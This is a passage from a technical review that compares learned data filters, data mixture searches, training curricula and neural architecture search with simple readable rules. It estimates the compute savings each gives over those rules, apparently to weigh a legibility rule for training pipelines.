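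At 1 billion parameters, the largest saving was 46.6 percent of the baseline's compute, after subtracting the compute used for filtering. This is a compute-equivalent gain of $1/(1 - 0.466)$, or about 1.9. It is the best of nine results (three measures on each of three datasets), and on some measures the model trained on filtered C4 never matched the baseline. But the figure probably understates the gain, because the team compared a finished baseline run with a filtered run partway through, before its learning rate had fully decayed.

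Meta-training took 58.4 percent of the compute needed to train one 1-billion-parameter model. A developer who achieved the largest saving would recover that compute during the second run. Unlike with VeLO, compute is therefore not the main obstacle.

The more serious problem is that the large savings came from weakly filtered text. Calian and colleagues also trained models on C4 and uncleaned C4 without DataRater, so their results allow a comparison they don't make themselves, between the rating network and C4's hand-written rules. These are the figures for 1-billion-parameter models:

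| Training text | HellaSwag | Average of five tests | Loss on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncleaned C4 | 35.0 | 41.9 | 3.01 |
| Uncleaned C4 with DataRater | 36.9 | 42.4 | 2.99 |
| C4 (hand-written rules) | 50.3 | 48.1 | 2.95 |
| C4 with DataRater | 50.8 | 48.9 | 2.97 |

The rules raised the HellaSwag score by 15 points, compared with 2 for the rating network. They also did better on each of the other four tests and on Wikipedia. The comparison is somewhat unfair to DataRater, because it was meant to help models learn uncleaned text faster, and uncleaned text contains a lot that no benchmark tests. A rating network with clean held-out text might have done much better. Calian and colleagues mention trying Wikipedia as the held-out text but give no figures.

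Applying DataRater to the cleaned text raised the average by 0.8 points but slightly worsened the loss on Wikipedia. Across all datasets, sizes and measures, results clearly declined in ten of 84 comparisons, six of them on C4.

### What the rating network drops

The low-rated documents in the Pile look much like ones an engineer would want to remove. Among them, Calian and colleagues found wrong text encodings, scanning errors, long stretches of whitespace, unprintable characters, lists and tables of numbers, private encryption keys and English in all capitals. They also replaced varying shares of the tokens in clean text with random ones, and the ratings fell as the share of random tokens rose.

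Rules could catch much of this. A limit on the share of capitals, digits or whitespace needs no neural network, and common heuristic filters already include similar limits. The C4 results also suggest a large overlap between the rules and the ratings, since the best share to discard was 10 percent after rule-based filtering and 50 percent before it. Fitting a short list of rules to the ratings and training a model on the documents those rules keep would test this directly. Calian and colleagues did not try this, so it is unknown how much of the gain would remain.

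Text in languages other than English also received low ratings. The Pile is over 97 percent English, so a page in another language does little to lower the held-out loss. More generally, Calian and colleagues warn that a rating network can devalue text about groups that the held-out data underrepresents. A reviewer could have predicted the low ratings for other languages from the choice of held-out data, but would have had to inspect the scores to learn about the tables of numbers.

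A developer can state a goal in a readable way by choosing the held-out data. When the held-out data consisted of curated conversations, the network rated forum and podcast text highly. *SkillRater* (2026) builds on this by training separate rating networks for capabilities such as visual understanding and reading text in images. But knowing the goal doesn't show a reviewer how the network scores examples to meet it.

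### Comparing the model with a reference model

A simpler method does without meta-gradients. In *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022) scored each example by the difference between two losses:

$$\text{score}(x) = \mathcal{L}(x;\ \text{current model}) - \mathcal{L}(x;\ \text{reference model})$$

The reference model is a small model trained only on held-out data. If the current model already predicts an example well, its loss is low and so is the score. If both models predict the example badly, subtracting the reference model's loss cancels the current model's loss, so the score is also low. This tends to happen when an example is mislabeled, ambiguous or unlike the held-out data. A high score therefore identifies something the current model could learn but hasn't yet. Mindermann and colleagues used Bayes' rule to show that the score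 approximates how much training on the example would improve predictions of the held-out data. DataRater's meta-gradient estimates the same quantity.

RHO-LOSS, a method that scores many examples and trains on only a few of them, reached the target accuracy on Clothing-1M in 18 times fewer steps than training on randomly chosen examples. Clothing-1M is a set of a million web photographs with many wrong labels. Scoring makes each step take more compute, however. With ten examples scored for every one used, it adds $10/3$ times the compute of training on the chosen examples, so the 18-fold reduction in steps is about a 4-fold reduction in compute.

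This advantage did not carry over to language. Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023), in *No Train No Gain*, trained BERT, an early language model, with a fixed time budget on one graphics card and counted the time spent on scoring. After 24 hours, the validation loss was 2.16 with RHO-LOSS and 2.10 without it. The team then repeated a 12-hour run without counting scoring time. RHO-LOSS achieved a slightly lower loss, 2.19 compared with 2.21, but scored worse on language tests, and the run took 5.3 times as long when scoring was included. The models had only 120 million parameters, but the result makes a saving in compute unlikely. RHO-LOSS may have done better on Clothing-1M because it could skip mislabeled photographs, whereas ordinary text has no labels to get wrong.

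*Rho-1* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) scored single tokens by the same difference in losses. The model still reads the whole document but learns only from the 60 or 70 percent of tokens with the highest scores. Lin and colleagues trained two existing models further on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages. With 1.1 billion parameters, the model averaged 38.1 percent on nine mathematics tests, compared with 21.6 percent after ordinary training on the same pages. With 7 billion, it averaged 66.2 percent, compared with 55.8. They report reaching the ordinary result five to ten times faster.

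Much of this gain may come from better data rather than the selection method. The reference model had trained on half a billion tokens of curated mathematics, some of it written by GPT models, and this text influenced which tokens counted. The baseline trained only on the web pages. A fairer baseline would also have trained on the curated mathematics. Lin and colleagues report an average improvement of at most 3.3 points in a setting without high-quality reference data.

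They also trained the smaller model on 80 billion tokens of more general text and gained an average of 6.8 points over 15 tests. The reference model for this experiment had learned from instruction data that included the OpenHermes 2.5 collection. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), the same collection supplied positive examples for DataComp-LM's classifier. A reference model can therefore depend on hand-picked documents about as much as a quality classifier does.

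JEST, a 2024 method from Google DeepMind, extends the idea from single examples to batches of captioned images. It selects the images together because, in the training it is meant for, the loss on each image depends on the others in the batch.

### Predicting influence, and why it is hard to learn

Another way to avoid long chains of derivatives is to measure some documents' effects directly and predict the rest. MATES, also from 2024, takes a training step on a single document and records how the loss on a reference task changes. It repeats this for a sample of documents, then trains a small model to predict the change from a document's text. The small model rates the rest of the corpus. MATES updates this small model as the language model learns, because a document that helps early in training may be redundant later.

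Any such rating model has to learn from a weak signal. Du, Zhao and Li (2026), in *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection*, measured this problem in image classification, using meta-gradients to select synthetic training images. The signal-to-noise ratio of the selection network's gradient was about a tenth of the classifier's. With small batches and raw images as input, learned selection did no better than using every image. With larger batches and more informative inputs, such as an image's position relative to the rest of the data, it did better than using every image by an average of 5.49 percent.

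A second problem follows from the meta-gradient formula. Documents with above-average alignment gain weight, which raises the average, so some that had been gaining weight fall below it and start to lose weight. If this continues, nearly all the weight ends up on one document. *Scalable, Transferable Meta-network for Data Selection Requires a Different Loss* (Du, Li and Yang, 2026) shows that a selection network can therefore become worse at telling useful examples from harmful ones the longer it trains. Stopping training at the right moment helps, but finding that moment takes trial and error.

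The TESS paper notes that DataRater needed a new rating network for each dataset, and that no earlier work had shown such a network working on data it had not been trained for. A developer can spread the compute used for meta-training over many runs only if the ratings remain valid when the data changes. TESS trains one language model on the training data and another on both the training and validation data. The difference between the two models' losses on an example is a fixed target that a selection network learns to predict. The paper reports that this network transferred to new datasets and from smaller models to larger ones, but the tests covered safety and instruction tuning, not pretraining.

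### DATAMASK selects for quality and diversity together

Rating documents one at a time ignores overlap between them. Ten excellent explanations of the same theorem may all score highly, although the tenth adds little. Fan, Xian and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning*, describe a method called DATAMASK that scores whole subsets instead:

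$$f(U) = \lambda\,\text{quality}(U) + (1-\lambda)\,\text{diversity}(U)$$

For a subset $U$, quality is the average of three classifiers' combined scores, and diversity is high when the documents' embeddings differ. The team set $\lambda$, which balances the two, to 0.5. Each document starts with a probability of being selected. The program draws 128 random subsets, computes $f$ for each, and raises the probabilities of documents in subsets with above-average $f$. It repeats this about 10,000 times for every million documents.

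DATAMASK learns which documents to select, but it doesn't learn from their effect on training. Its search trains no language model and uses quality scores from existing classifiers, including those of DataComp-LM and FineWeb-Edu. It therefore shows what careful selection can add to those scores.

Fan and colleagues used DATAMASK to select 1.5 trillion tokens, a tenth of FineWeb, and compared models trained on different datasets by their average scores on 12 tests. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 400 billion tokens averaged 44.9 with unselected FineWeb, 47.2 with the best competing dataset and 48.1 with DATAMASK. A mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters, 680 million of them active, was trained on 300 billion tokens and averaged 50.7 with unselected FineWeb, 52.2 with the best competing dataset and 52.6 with DATAMASK. DATAMASK's lead over the best competing dataset was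 0.9 points for the first model and 0.4 for the second. Some of that lead may come from combining three classifiers, since most of the competing datasets relied on one.

The selection took about 15 hours on 384 GPUs, while training the 1.5-billion-parameter model took about two days. Selection would add roughly 30 percent to the compute for a single run of that size, but the share falls if the run is larger or the dataset is reused.

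### The gain over rule-cleaned text

Among the DataRater experiments, only those on C4 started from text that readable rules had already cleaned. Between 400 million and 1 billion parameters, the baseline's loss on C4 fell from 2.92 to 2.64 as compute rose about eightfold. With 1 billion parameters, DataRater lowered the loss from 2.64 to 2.63. On a straight line between the two baseline results, this corresponds to a gain of

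$$8^{\,0.01/0.28} \approx 1.08$$

or about 1.06 after subtracting the compute for scoring. Because the published losses have only two decimal places, the true value could lie anywhere between about 1.0 and 1.14. HellaSwag gives a similar result by the same method, but the loss on Wikipedia gives a gain of 0.85, which means that filtering wasted compute on that measure.

DataRater's compute-equivalent gain over C4's rules is therefore about 1.05, with a plausible range of 1.0 to 1.1. Calian and colleagues did not compare DataRater with a quality classifier, so we have no basis for multiplying this gain by the 1.2 to 2 estimated for classifiers. The largest model they tested had 1 billion parameters and trained on about 25 billion tokens, which took about $1.5 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs, or roughly 1/7,000 of the pretraining compute for the larger Olmo model.

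## Learned curricula and data mixtures

Filters and rating networks select the documents a model trains on. Developers must also choose how much data comes from each source and the order in which the model trains on it. They can automate both choices, but some methods are much harder to review than others. An automated search for a mixture produces a short list of percentages that anyone can read, whereas a teacher network that picks the next task is a neural component that runs during training.

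### DoReMi compares two small models

*DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) uses two small training runs to set each source's share of the training data. The first run trains a 280-million-parameter reference model on an existing mixture. The second trains a proxy model of the same size and subtracts the reference model's loss from the proxy's on each token. *DoReMi* then averages these differences for each source, counting negative ones as zero. The resulting excess loss is large when the reference model predicts a source well but the proxy doesn't yet. Mindermann and colleagues scored individual examples by nearly the same difference.

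If source $i$ has a share of $\alpha_i$ and an excess loss of $\lambda_i$, each step changes its share to

$$\alpha_i' = \frac{\alpha_i\, e^{\lambda_i}}{\sum_j \alpha_j\, e^{\lambda_j}}$$

apart from a small correction that keeps every share above zero. Three sources with equal shares and excess losses of 0.3, 0.1 and 0 would move to 39, 32 and 29 percent. The proxy model then learns more from the sources where it lags. At the end, the program averages the shares over the whole run, and the developer trains the large model on that average.

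Xie and colleagues tried this on the Pile, whose makers had chosen the default shares by judgement. The method raised general web text from 11 to 61 percent of the mixture and cut scientific papers from arXiv from 10.5 to 0.4 percent. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the new mixture reached the baseline's accuracy in 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. The two small runs took 8 percent of the large model's compute, so total compute would fall by a factor of about 2.2 even if the developer used the shares only once.

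The Pile's default shares were a weak baseline, however. The makers of a second dataset, GLaM, had tuned its shares on benchmark tasks, and after two rounds DoReMi's shares did about as well. That is a good result for a method that uses no benchmarks, but it means the compute-equivalent gain over a tuned mixture is about 1.

### RegMix fits a regression to many small runs

*RegMix* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) trained 512 tiny models, each on a different random mixture of 17 sources from the Pile, and fitted a regression that predicts a model's loss on web text from its mixture. It then used the regression to score many simulated mixtures and averaged the 100 with the lowest predicted loss. Training the tiny models took less than 2 percent of the compute needed to train one model with 1 billion parameters.

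The method assumes that mixtures keep their ranking as models grow. In a test on 64 larger models with 1 billion parameters, the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.97. Liu and colleagues then compared mixtures by average score on 14 benchmark tasks:

| Mixture for a 1-billion-parameter model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Shares chosen by the Pile's makers | 45.1 |
| Online data mixing | 45.0 |
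| DoReMi | 46.8 |
| Web text only | 46.8 |
| RegMix | 47.3 |

RegMix clearly beat the human-chosen shares, including in runs that trained 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. But training on web text alone, which requires no search, gave most of the same improvement. The comparison is a little unfair to DoReMi and online data mixing, because Liu and colleagues took their shares from earlier papers and rescaled them to the 17 sources still available.

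### Simple rules are hard to beat

The simplest rules give every source an equal share, or a share proportional to its size. Temperature sampling lies between the two. If a source makes up a fraction $p_i$ of the available text, its share becomes

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

With $T = 1$, each language's share is proportional to its amount of text, and a large $T$ makes the shares nearly equal. Several multilingual models have used $T = 3.33$. If one language had 1 percent of the text and another had 99 percent, this setting would raise the smaller language's share to about 20 percent.

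UniMax, another rule, aims for equal shares but limits how often any source may repeat. Suppose a developer wants 600 billion tokens from sources of 1,000, 100 and 10 billion, with at most two passes through each. Equal shares would be 200 billion each. The smallest source can supply at most 20 billion and the middle one at most 200 billion, so the largest supplies the other 380 billion.

*Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (Held, Paranjape and colleagues, 2025) compared UniMax with eight other mixtures on the same data, using models of 550 million to 4.1 billion parameters. One setting had plenty of text, and the other imitated the repetition in a much longer run. UniMax did best overall in both, ahead of a hand-adjusted mixture from an earlier Olmo model, three versions of DoReMi and two of online data mixing. Mixtures that gave each source a nearly equal share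 did well with plenty of text but poorly when it was scarce, while those nearly proportional to source size did the opposite.

Online data mixing changes each source's share of the training data during the final run, using a multi-armed bandit algorithm that favours the sources with the highest recent reward. Held and colleagues tested two versions because the published formula and the released code differed. In the formula, the effect of the rewards fades to nothing as training continues, so the shares drift towards equality. The paper's results came from the code, so a reviewer who read only the paper would have approved a different algorithm from the one that produced them.

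Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) found a similar result in *Aioli*, using models of 160 million parameters. None of the existing methods they tried consistently beat equal shares across six combinations of sources, and some were up to 6.9 points worse in perplexity, the exponential of the loss. The relationship these methods assumed between shares and loss fitted real training runs well, so the researchers attributed the failures to poor estimates of how much each source helps the others. Their own method, Aioli, estimates these effects from the current run and adjusts the shares during training. It beat equal shares on all six combinations, but by an average of only 0.27 points.

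Held and colleagues improved on UniMax. Their method, UtiliMax, trains one small model on each source and uses the benchmark results to shift UniMax's shares towards the more useful sources. The paper's headline speedup of up to 10.6 times is relative to manual mixtures, so it is weak evidence of the gain over UniMax. The 17 small runs took about a third as much compute as the largest model in the comparison. Asking an existing language model to rate samples from each source gave similar results using about a two-hundredth of the compute. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) write in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* that equal and proportional shares are still strong baselines for new methods.

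### The search behind Olmo 3

The swarm of small models that set Olmo 3's data mixture is a refinement of RegMix. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, describe the method and test its design choices one by one. For each benchmark task $i$, they fit a formula to the swarm's results:

$$\hat{f}_i(p) = c_i + e^{A_{i1}p_1 + A_{i2}p_2 + \cdots + A_{im}p_m}$$

Here $p_j$ is the share of domain $j$, and $\hat{f}_i$ is the predicted loss on correct answers to task $i$, measured in bits per byte. A negative $A_{ij}$ means more text from domain $j$ helps with task $i$. The program adds a penalty for straying far from proportional shares when it searches for the best ones.

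RegMix had used a large collection of decision trees for its regression, which is much harder to read than this formula. The trees predicted better than a linear model when Liu and colleagues had 512 runs to fit them. With 128 runs, Chen, Murray and colleagues got better final models from the formula. They also found that very small models are unreliable guides. Rankings from models with 1 million parameters had a correlation of 0.73 with those at 1 billion, compared with 0.89 for models with 30 million. (RegMix's nominal 1-million-parameter models were apparently closer to 15 million, which may be why they worked.)

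In a published simulation of a development process that ended with 64 domains, a model with 1 billion parameters trained on the learned mixture needed about 20,000 steps to match the result that proportional shares reached after 61,000, a 3.05-fold gain. By the usual rule of thumb, the small runs used about a quarter as much compute as the full-length run. Including that compute would reduce the gain to about 1.75-fold if the mixture were used for only one run at that size. For a run at the size of the larger Olmo model, the small runs' compute would be negligible.

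This figure overstates the general improvement because the search minimized loss on the same 52 tasks that were used to measure the result, and because the baseline, proportional shares, ignores quality. The main comparison did not include a UniMax run or a hand-tuned mixture. For the web topics in Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues report an average improvement of 0.056 bits per byte over proportional shares, but 13 of 54 tasks got worse. The search had moved the mixture strongly towards science and software, so some declines in other areas are unsurprising.

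People also made several of the decisions. The Olmo team fixed the mix at 75% web text and 25% code while it searched for the best combination of programming languages. For the later stage on 100 billion tokens, it tested candidate datasets in short training runs, usually mixing each one equally with web text, and then tested full mixtures. Any developer could continue this ordinary experimentation under a legibility rule.

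### Small runs repeat less text

A mixture that works in a short run may be badly wrong for a long one, because a small, good source runs out and has to be repeated. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) combined FineWeb with 117 million tokens from Wikipedia and searched for the share of each that gave the lowest loss on held-out Wikipedia text. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, a run one sixteenth of the full length gave a web share that was wrong by 85 percentage points. The resulting mixture had far too much Wikipedia text, because the short run hardly had to repeat any.

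The remedy is to shrink the data along with the run, as Reflection does on Beam's scaling ladder. If a run of $T$ tokens draws a share $h$ of them from a source of $n$ tokens, it passes through that source $Th/n$ times. Dividing both $T$ and $n$ by 16 leaves the number of passes unchanged. With this correction, the error fell to 0.10.

The correction increased the error for models with 30 million parameters. Developers could do without it by training runs of several lengths and extrapolating, but extrapolating from four lengths took 94 percent as many tokens as the full run, which defeats the purpose of a search meant to save compute. Olmo 3's method caps repetition when it chooses each source's final share, but a cap doesn't account for how the value of a source falls with each pass. The method's gain, measured at 1 billion parameters, could therefore shrink in a run of several trillion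 tokens.

### Reading a list of percentages

A reviewer can learn a good deal from a data mixture. For example, DoReMi's mixture for the Pile contains very little arXiv text. If that seems unwise, the reviewer can ask that arXiv make up at least 5 percent of the mixture, and the developer can test the change with a small training run.

The list doesn't show why these shares work. When Xie and colleagues repeated the search with a proxy model of 1 billion parameters, a different web collection received the largest increase, so very different lists may perform about equally well. Liu and colleagues found that a small collection of philosophy papers appeared to improve predictions on every other source, but they offered no explanation. The percentages also don't show which documents each source contains, so a reviewer who approves 60 percent web text is approving whatever web documents the filters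 let through.

The names of the domains can also conceal an opaque component, as the document labels in Olmo's privacy screen do. A 10 percent share for software development, for example, goes to whatever pages the topic classifier gave that label. A strict legibility rule would ban that classifier, so the developer could set shares only for groups that a readable rule can define. Liu and colleagues tried one such grouping, 100 domains defined by web address. Their regression ranked mixtures of these domains almost perfectly for models with 60 million parameters, but they did not report training a large model on the resulting mixture.

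### The order of examples

Showing a neural network easy examples first, as a teacher would, seems to help little in standard image training. In *When Do Curricula Work?*, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) tried thousands of orderings, including easy examples first, hard examples first and random order. All three started with a small part of the dataset and gradually added the rest. On standard benchmarks the benefits were marginal, and random order did as well as the others or better, so any benefit came from the growing dataset and not from the order. Starting with easy examples did help when training time was short or many labels were wrong.

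*An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks*, a mathematical study from 2021, also found a setting in which order makes no difference under standard training. One might expect large language models to behave differently, because they see most of their data only once or a few times, which resembles the case of limited training time.

The results from pretraining are mixed. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) sorted text by simple measures such as length, variety of vocabulary and how well it compresses. In three settings, the researchers took the data that an ordered run had used up to its best point, shuffled it and trained again. The shuffled run beat the ordinary random baseline, which suggests that leaving out the hardest text helped, but the ordered run did better still. This shows that order can matter. It doesn't show that a developer would finish with a better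 model, because the researchers picked settings where the ordered run peaked early and then declined.

*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared a random order with three orders based on linguistic difficulty. Every model passed through the same phases of learning. Small models trained more stably with the ordered data, but the differences narrowed as the models grew. Sorting by difficulty also changed when the models saw each source, so the experiment can't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of source timing.

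Developers commonly vary the mixture over time, saving their best sources for the end. *Gaperon* (2025) trained a set of English and French models on up to six successive mixtures, starting with 70 to 80 percent web text and moving towards instructions and other curated material. People wrote this schedule, and it fits in a small table. *Beyond Random Sampling* uses only formulas to measure difficulty in its three settings, so a legibility rule would allow all of these curricula.

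### Teachers for game-playing agents

The choice of training tasks matters more in reinforcement learning, because an agent learns nothing from a task it always fails and little from one it has mastered. Much of the research uses games and mazes in which a program can generate endless levels. The usual baseline, domain randomization, picks levels at random.

Prioritized level replay, which Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel introduced in a 2021 paper, scores each level the agent has played by the average size of the error in the agent's predictions of its future reward. It replays levels more often if their scores are high or out of date. On Procgen, a set of 16 games, the method combined with an existing data-augmentation technique raised game scores on unseen levels by 76 percent over standard training. That baseline used random sampling and no augmentation, so the gain reflects both changes.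 The sampling rule is readable and needs no network beyond those the agent already has.

PAIRED, a method from 2020, trains a network to design the levels. Rewarding this generator whenever the agent fails would produce impossible mazes. PAIRED therefore trains a second agent and rewards the generator for the difference between the two agents' results:

$$\text{regret} \approx R_{\text{second agent}} - R_{\text{first agent}}$$

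Both agents score zero on an impossible maze, so the generator is rewarded only for mazes that one of them can solve. Agents trained this way solved some difficult mazes that agents trained on random mazes failed to solve.

Methods without a trained generator network soon outperformed PAIRED. Later in 2021, Jiang and colleagues showed that a version of prioritized level replay, which only selects from random levels, transferred better to new mazes and racetracks than PAIRED did. ACCEL, from 2022, also dropped the generator network. It starts with simple levels and gradually makes them more complex by making small random edits to those with high estimated regret and keeping the edited levels that score well. ACCEL outperformed both earlier methods on hard mazes.

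In *No Regrets*, a 2024 paper, Rutherford and colleagues found that the scores these methods use in practice track the agent's success rate rather than its true regret, so agents spent much of their time on levels they had already mastered. The team instead estimated the success rate $p$ on each level and favoured levels with a high value of $p(1-p)$, which peaks when the agent succeeds half the time. This even simpler rule beat the existing methods in several environments where each attempt either succeeds or fails.

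### Success rates in language-model training

The same expression appears when developers train language models on problems with checkable answers. In a common method, the model makes $G$ attempts at each problem, and the program compares each reward with the group's average. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, all the differences are zero and the model learns nothing. With a success rate of $p$, the chance of a useful group is

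$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

If a model solves a problem half the time, eight attempts have a 99 percent chance of including both a success and a failure. That chance drops to 34 percent when the success rate is 5 or 95 percent, and to 8 percent when it is 1 or 99 percent.

Two 2025 methods choose training problems with rules that take a few lines of code. DAPO, a training recipe from ByteDance, discards groups of attempts that all succeed or all fail, and keeps sampling problems until the batch is full. Adding this rule raised the score on a mathematics competition from 42 to 50 percent, the largest single gain after the initial changes to the recipe, though the comparison was between successive versions and not a full set of repeated runs. Foster and colleagues adapted the $p(1-p)$ rule from games and reported faster training with two algorithms on two sets of mathematics problems.

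The program can discard a problem only after the model has attempted it. If a fraction $u$ of groups is useless, filling a batch takes $1/(1-u)$ times as many attempts. A network that predicted difficulty perfectly would avoid this waste, saving up to half the attempts when $u$ is one half. In a 2025 paper on prompt curriculum learning, Gao and colleagues trained a network to predict difficulty and reported that it found problems of medium difficulty 12 to 17 times faster than making attempts did. That figure covers only the selection of problems, so the saving over a whole training run is much smaller.

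A table of each problem's past success rates would avoid much of the same waste if the model returns to the same problems. The network should have a larger advantage when most problems are new. A reviewer could check such a network more easily than most learned components, because its predictions can soon be compared with actual success rates. The reviewer could still fail to notice that a network systematically avoided one subject if its predictions on other subjects were good.

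Some teachers write the problems themselves. In R-Zero, another method from 2025, one copy of a language model earns a reward for inventing problems that a second copy answers inconsistently. The second copy then trains on those problems, treating its own most frequent answer as correct. The reported gain of about 6.5 points in mathematics, for a 4-billion-parameter model, is measured against the same model before this training. Estimating the legibility tax would instead require comparing R-Zero with a success-rate rule applied to a good collection of existing problems.

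### Gains over a tuned simple rule

Searched data mixtures have a compute-equivalent gain of up to about 3 over proportional ones, on the tasks that guided the search. Over a tuned mixture or UniMax, the gain is probably between 1.0 and 1.3. The lower figure comes from DoReMi, and the upper one from RegMix's half-point lead over web text alone. In the GneissWeb experiments, ten times as much data raised the average score by about 4 points, and at that rate half a point corresponds to a factor of $10^{0.5/4.05}$, or 1.3. The tests differ and half a point may be noise, so 1.1 is a reasonable central estimate. A legibility rule would not reduce this gain where readable rules define the domains. Nobody has measured how much of the gain depends on topics that a classifier assigns.

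Learning the order of pretraining examples gives a gain of about 1.0x, meaning no improvement, over a random order within a hand-written schedule. In reinforcement learning, rules that choose problems by success rate improve on random sampling, but these rules are readable. A teacher model trained to choose problems also gains about 1.0x over such a rule on present evidence, and perhaps 1.1x to 1.2x where generating attempts uses most of the compute and problems rarely repeat. This higher range is a judgement based on how many attempts a predictor could save, since no experiment described here compares a trained teacher with a well-tuned table of success rates at equal total compute.

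## Neural architecture search

Neural architecture search produces code for the layers of a network, much as an automated search for a data mixture produces a list of percentages. Training then needs only that code, so a rule against opaque components would leave most of the gains intact, provided that reviewers accept a design that nobody can fully explain. The gains in training are smaller than the published figures suggest. Recent searches have improved inference (running a finished model) more than training.

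### One candidate in a search

A search needs a search space (the set of designs it may consider), a strategy for choosing which design to try next, and a way to estimate performance without training every design in full. *Primer* (So et al., 2021) searched for a transformer that learns language with less compute. Each program in its search space defined a block of layers that the model repeats. The programs combined basic operations such as addition and matrix multiplication, so they had to build even attention, the mechanism by which a token draws on earlier ones, from those operations.

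Suppose the search software copies the standard transformer and makes one random change, squaring the output of a function in the feed-forward part of the layer, which processes each token separately. The software turns the modified design into code and trains a model of about 35 million parameters on short passages of text. The goal was the lowest perplexity after 24 hours on a TPU, but the team used seven hours as a stand-in and stopped candidates early if they did worse than the median, so the average candidate took 1.1 hours. If this candidate does well, it joins the population and can become a parent of later candidates. After about 25,000 candidates, the team retrained the best 100 and picked the winner.

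Evolutionary search needs only a score for each candidate, so it works in almost any search space, but it requires many training runs. It also depends on a good starting point. In Primer's search space, 78 percent of random programs the same length as the transformer's could not train for even five minutes, so the search began with a population of transformer copies.

Gradient-based search avoids separate runs by blending the options. In DARTS, a 2018 method, each position in the network computes every candidate operation $o$ and mixes the results:

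$$\bar{o}(x) = \sum_o \frac{e^{\alpha_o}}{\sum_{o'} e^{\alpha_{o'}}}\; o(x)$$

Backpropagation adjusts the numbers $\alpha_o$ along with the network's weights, and the final design keeps the operation with the largest $\alpha_o$ at each position. An operation that works well in the blend may work badly on its own.

Weight sharing trains one large network, a supernet, in which each candidate is a path. Each training step uses a different path, and the software later scores the candidates using the shared weights. ENAS, also from 2018, reduced the compute for a search about a thousandfold this way. The shared weights suit no candidate perfectly, so the scores may rank the candidates wrongly.

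### Early successes and two awkward checks

The method first became prominent in image recognition. Google's NASNet (2017) was found by a search that used about 500 GPUs for four days. It classified 82.7 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly, 1.2 percentage points more than the best hand-designed network, with 28 percent less compute per image. EfficientNet (2019) reached 84.3 percent and ran 6.1 times as fast as the best earlier network. Its developers found a small network by search and then enlarged it with a hand-designed rule, so the search accounts for only part of the gain.

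Li and Talwalkar found in 2019 that random search with early stopping did at least as well as ENAS on an image benchmark and a language benchmark. In 2020, Yang and colleagues compared eight search methods on five image datasets and found that many barely beat the average of random designs from the same search space. Training tricks such as stronger data augmentation affected accuracy more than the architecture did. Random search can do so well, according to So and colleagues, because researchers often restrict the search space to designs that already resemble good ones. Much of the apparent gain from search therefore came from the people who designed the search space.

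An early result of architecture search in language was the Evolved Transformer (2019), which matched a large transformer at translation with 37.6 percent fewer parameters. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues trained it and many other variants with the same recipe, at about 220 million parameters. Its final loss was 1.890, compared with 1.865 for the plain transformer, and it completed 20 percent fewer training steps per second. SwiGLU, a hand-designed change to the feed-forward layers, lowered the loss to 1.806 and barely slowed training.

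### Primer's savings at larger scale

Two changes account for most of Primer's improvement. One squares the output of ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero, giving $\max(0, x)^2$. The other adds a small convolution to attention, which mixes each token's numbers with those of the two tokens before it. So and colleagues report that Primer matched the original T5 architecture with 4.2 times less compute. They also trained T5++, a version of T5 with SwiGLU and other hand-designed improvements. The table gives the training time each model needed, at 537 million parameters:

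| Target perplexity | Original T5 | T5++ | Primer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.25 | 15,700 TPU-hours | 4,600 | 3,800 |
| 12.69 | Not reached | 16,500 | 8,300 |

The hand-designed improvements alone cut the compute needed to reach the first target by a factor of 3.4, and Primer cut it by only a further factor of 1.2. At the second target, Primer's saving over T5++ was a factor of 2.0. But the T5++ run had by then used about 1,900 tokens per parameter, roughly as many as Llama 3 8B, and comparing against such a long run makes compute savings look large. The Primer paper acknowledges this problem, and used a run of that length to match the published T5 recipe. Its largest test, at 1.9 billion parameters, found a threefold saving, but over a transformer without SwiGLU.

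Later tests at larger scale have mostly gone against squared ReLU, Primer's main change. *Training nGPT* (2026) compares it with SwiGLU in nGPT, a transformer variant that keeps its internal vectors at a fixed length. SwiGLU had the lower training loss, by a margin that grew with model size to 1 percent at 30 billion parameters. It also ran up to 5 percent slower, and the paper puts its net advantage at 15 to 20 percent. This fits the usual conversion, in which a 1 percent fall in loss at an exponent of 0.05 gives a factor of 1.22 before the slowdown.

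In *ParGLU* (2026), squared ReLU did better instead, with a loss of 3.048 against 3.064, but the mixture-of-experts model had only 75 million parameters and the comparison used one random seed. A layer that combined the two functions did better than either. Model size may explain the disagreement. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten architectures and found that the best one can change as models grow.

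Nvidia's Nemotron-3 models use squared ReLU, which suggests that it is at least competitive. It is much less clear that it saves compute over SwiGLU, and neither of these later tests covers Primer's convolutions. Hand-designed changes have a poor record too. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) tests 20 modifications proposed since 2021. Two passed a strict statistical test at 1.2 billion parameters, but one of them failed to train at 3 billion with any of three seeds.

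### Puzzle removes what a trained model can spare

Training a large language model even once is so expensive that few developers can compare architectures by training each one in full. Nvidia's researchers have instead started from a trained model and searched for a faster version of it. *Puzzle* (Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an 80-layer model from Meta. Each layer could use any of six versions of its attention part and nine of its feed-forward part, including smaller versions and the option of leaving the part out. That makes 54 combinations per layer and $54^{80}$, or about $10^{138}$, possible models.

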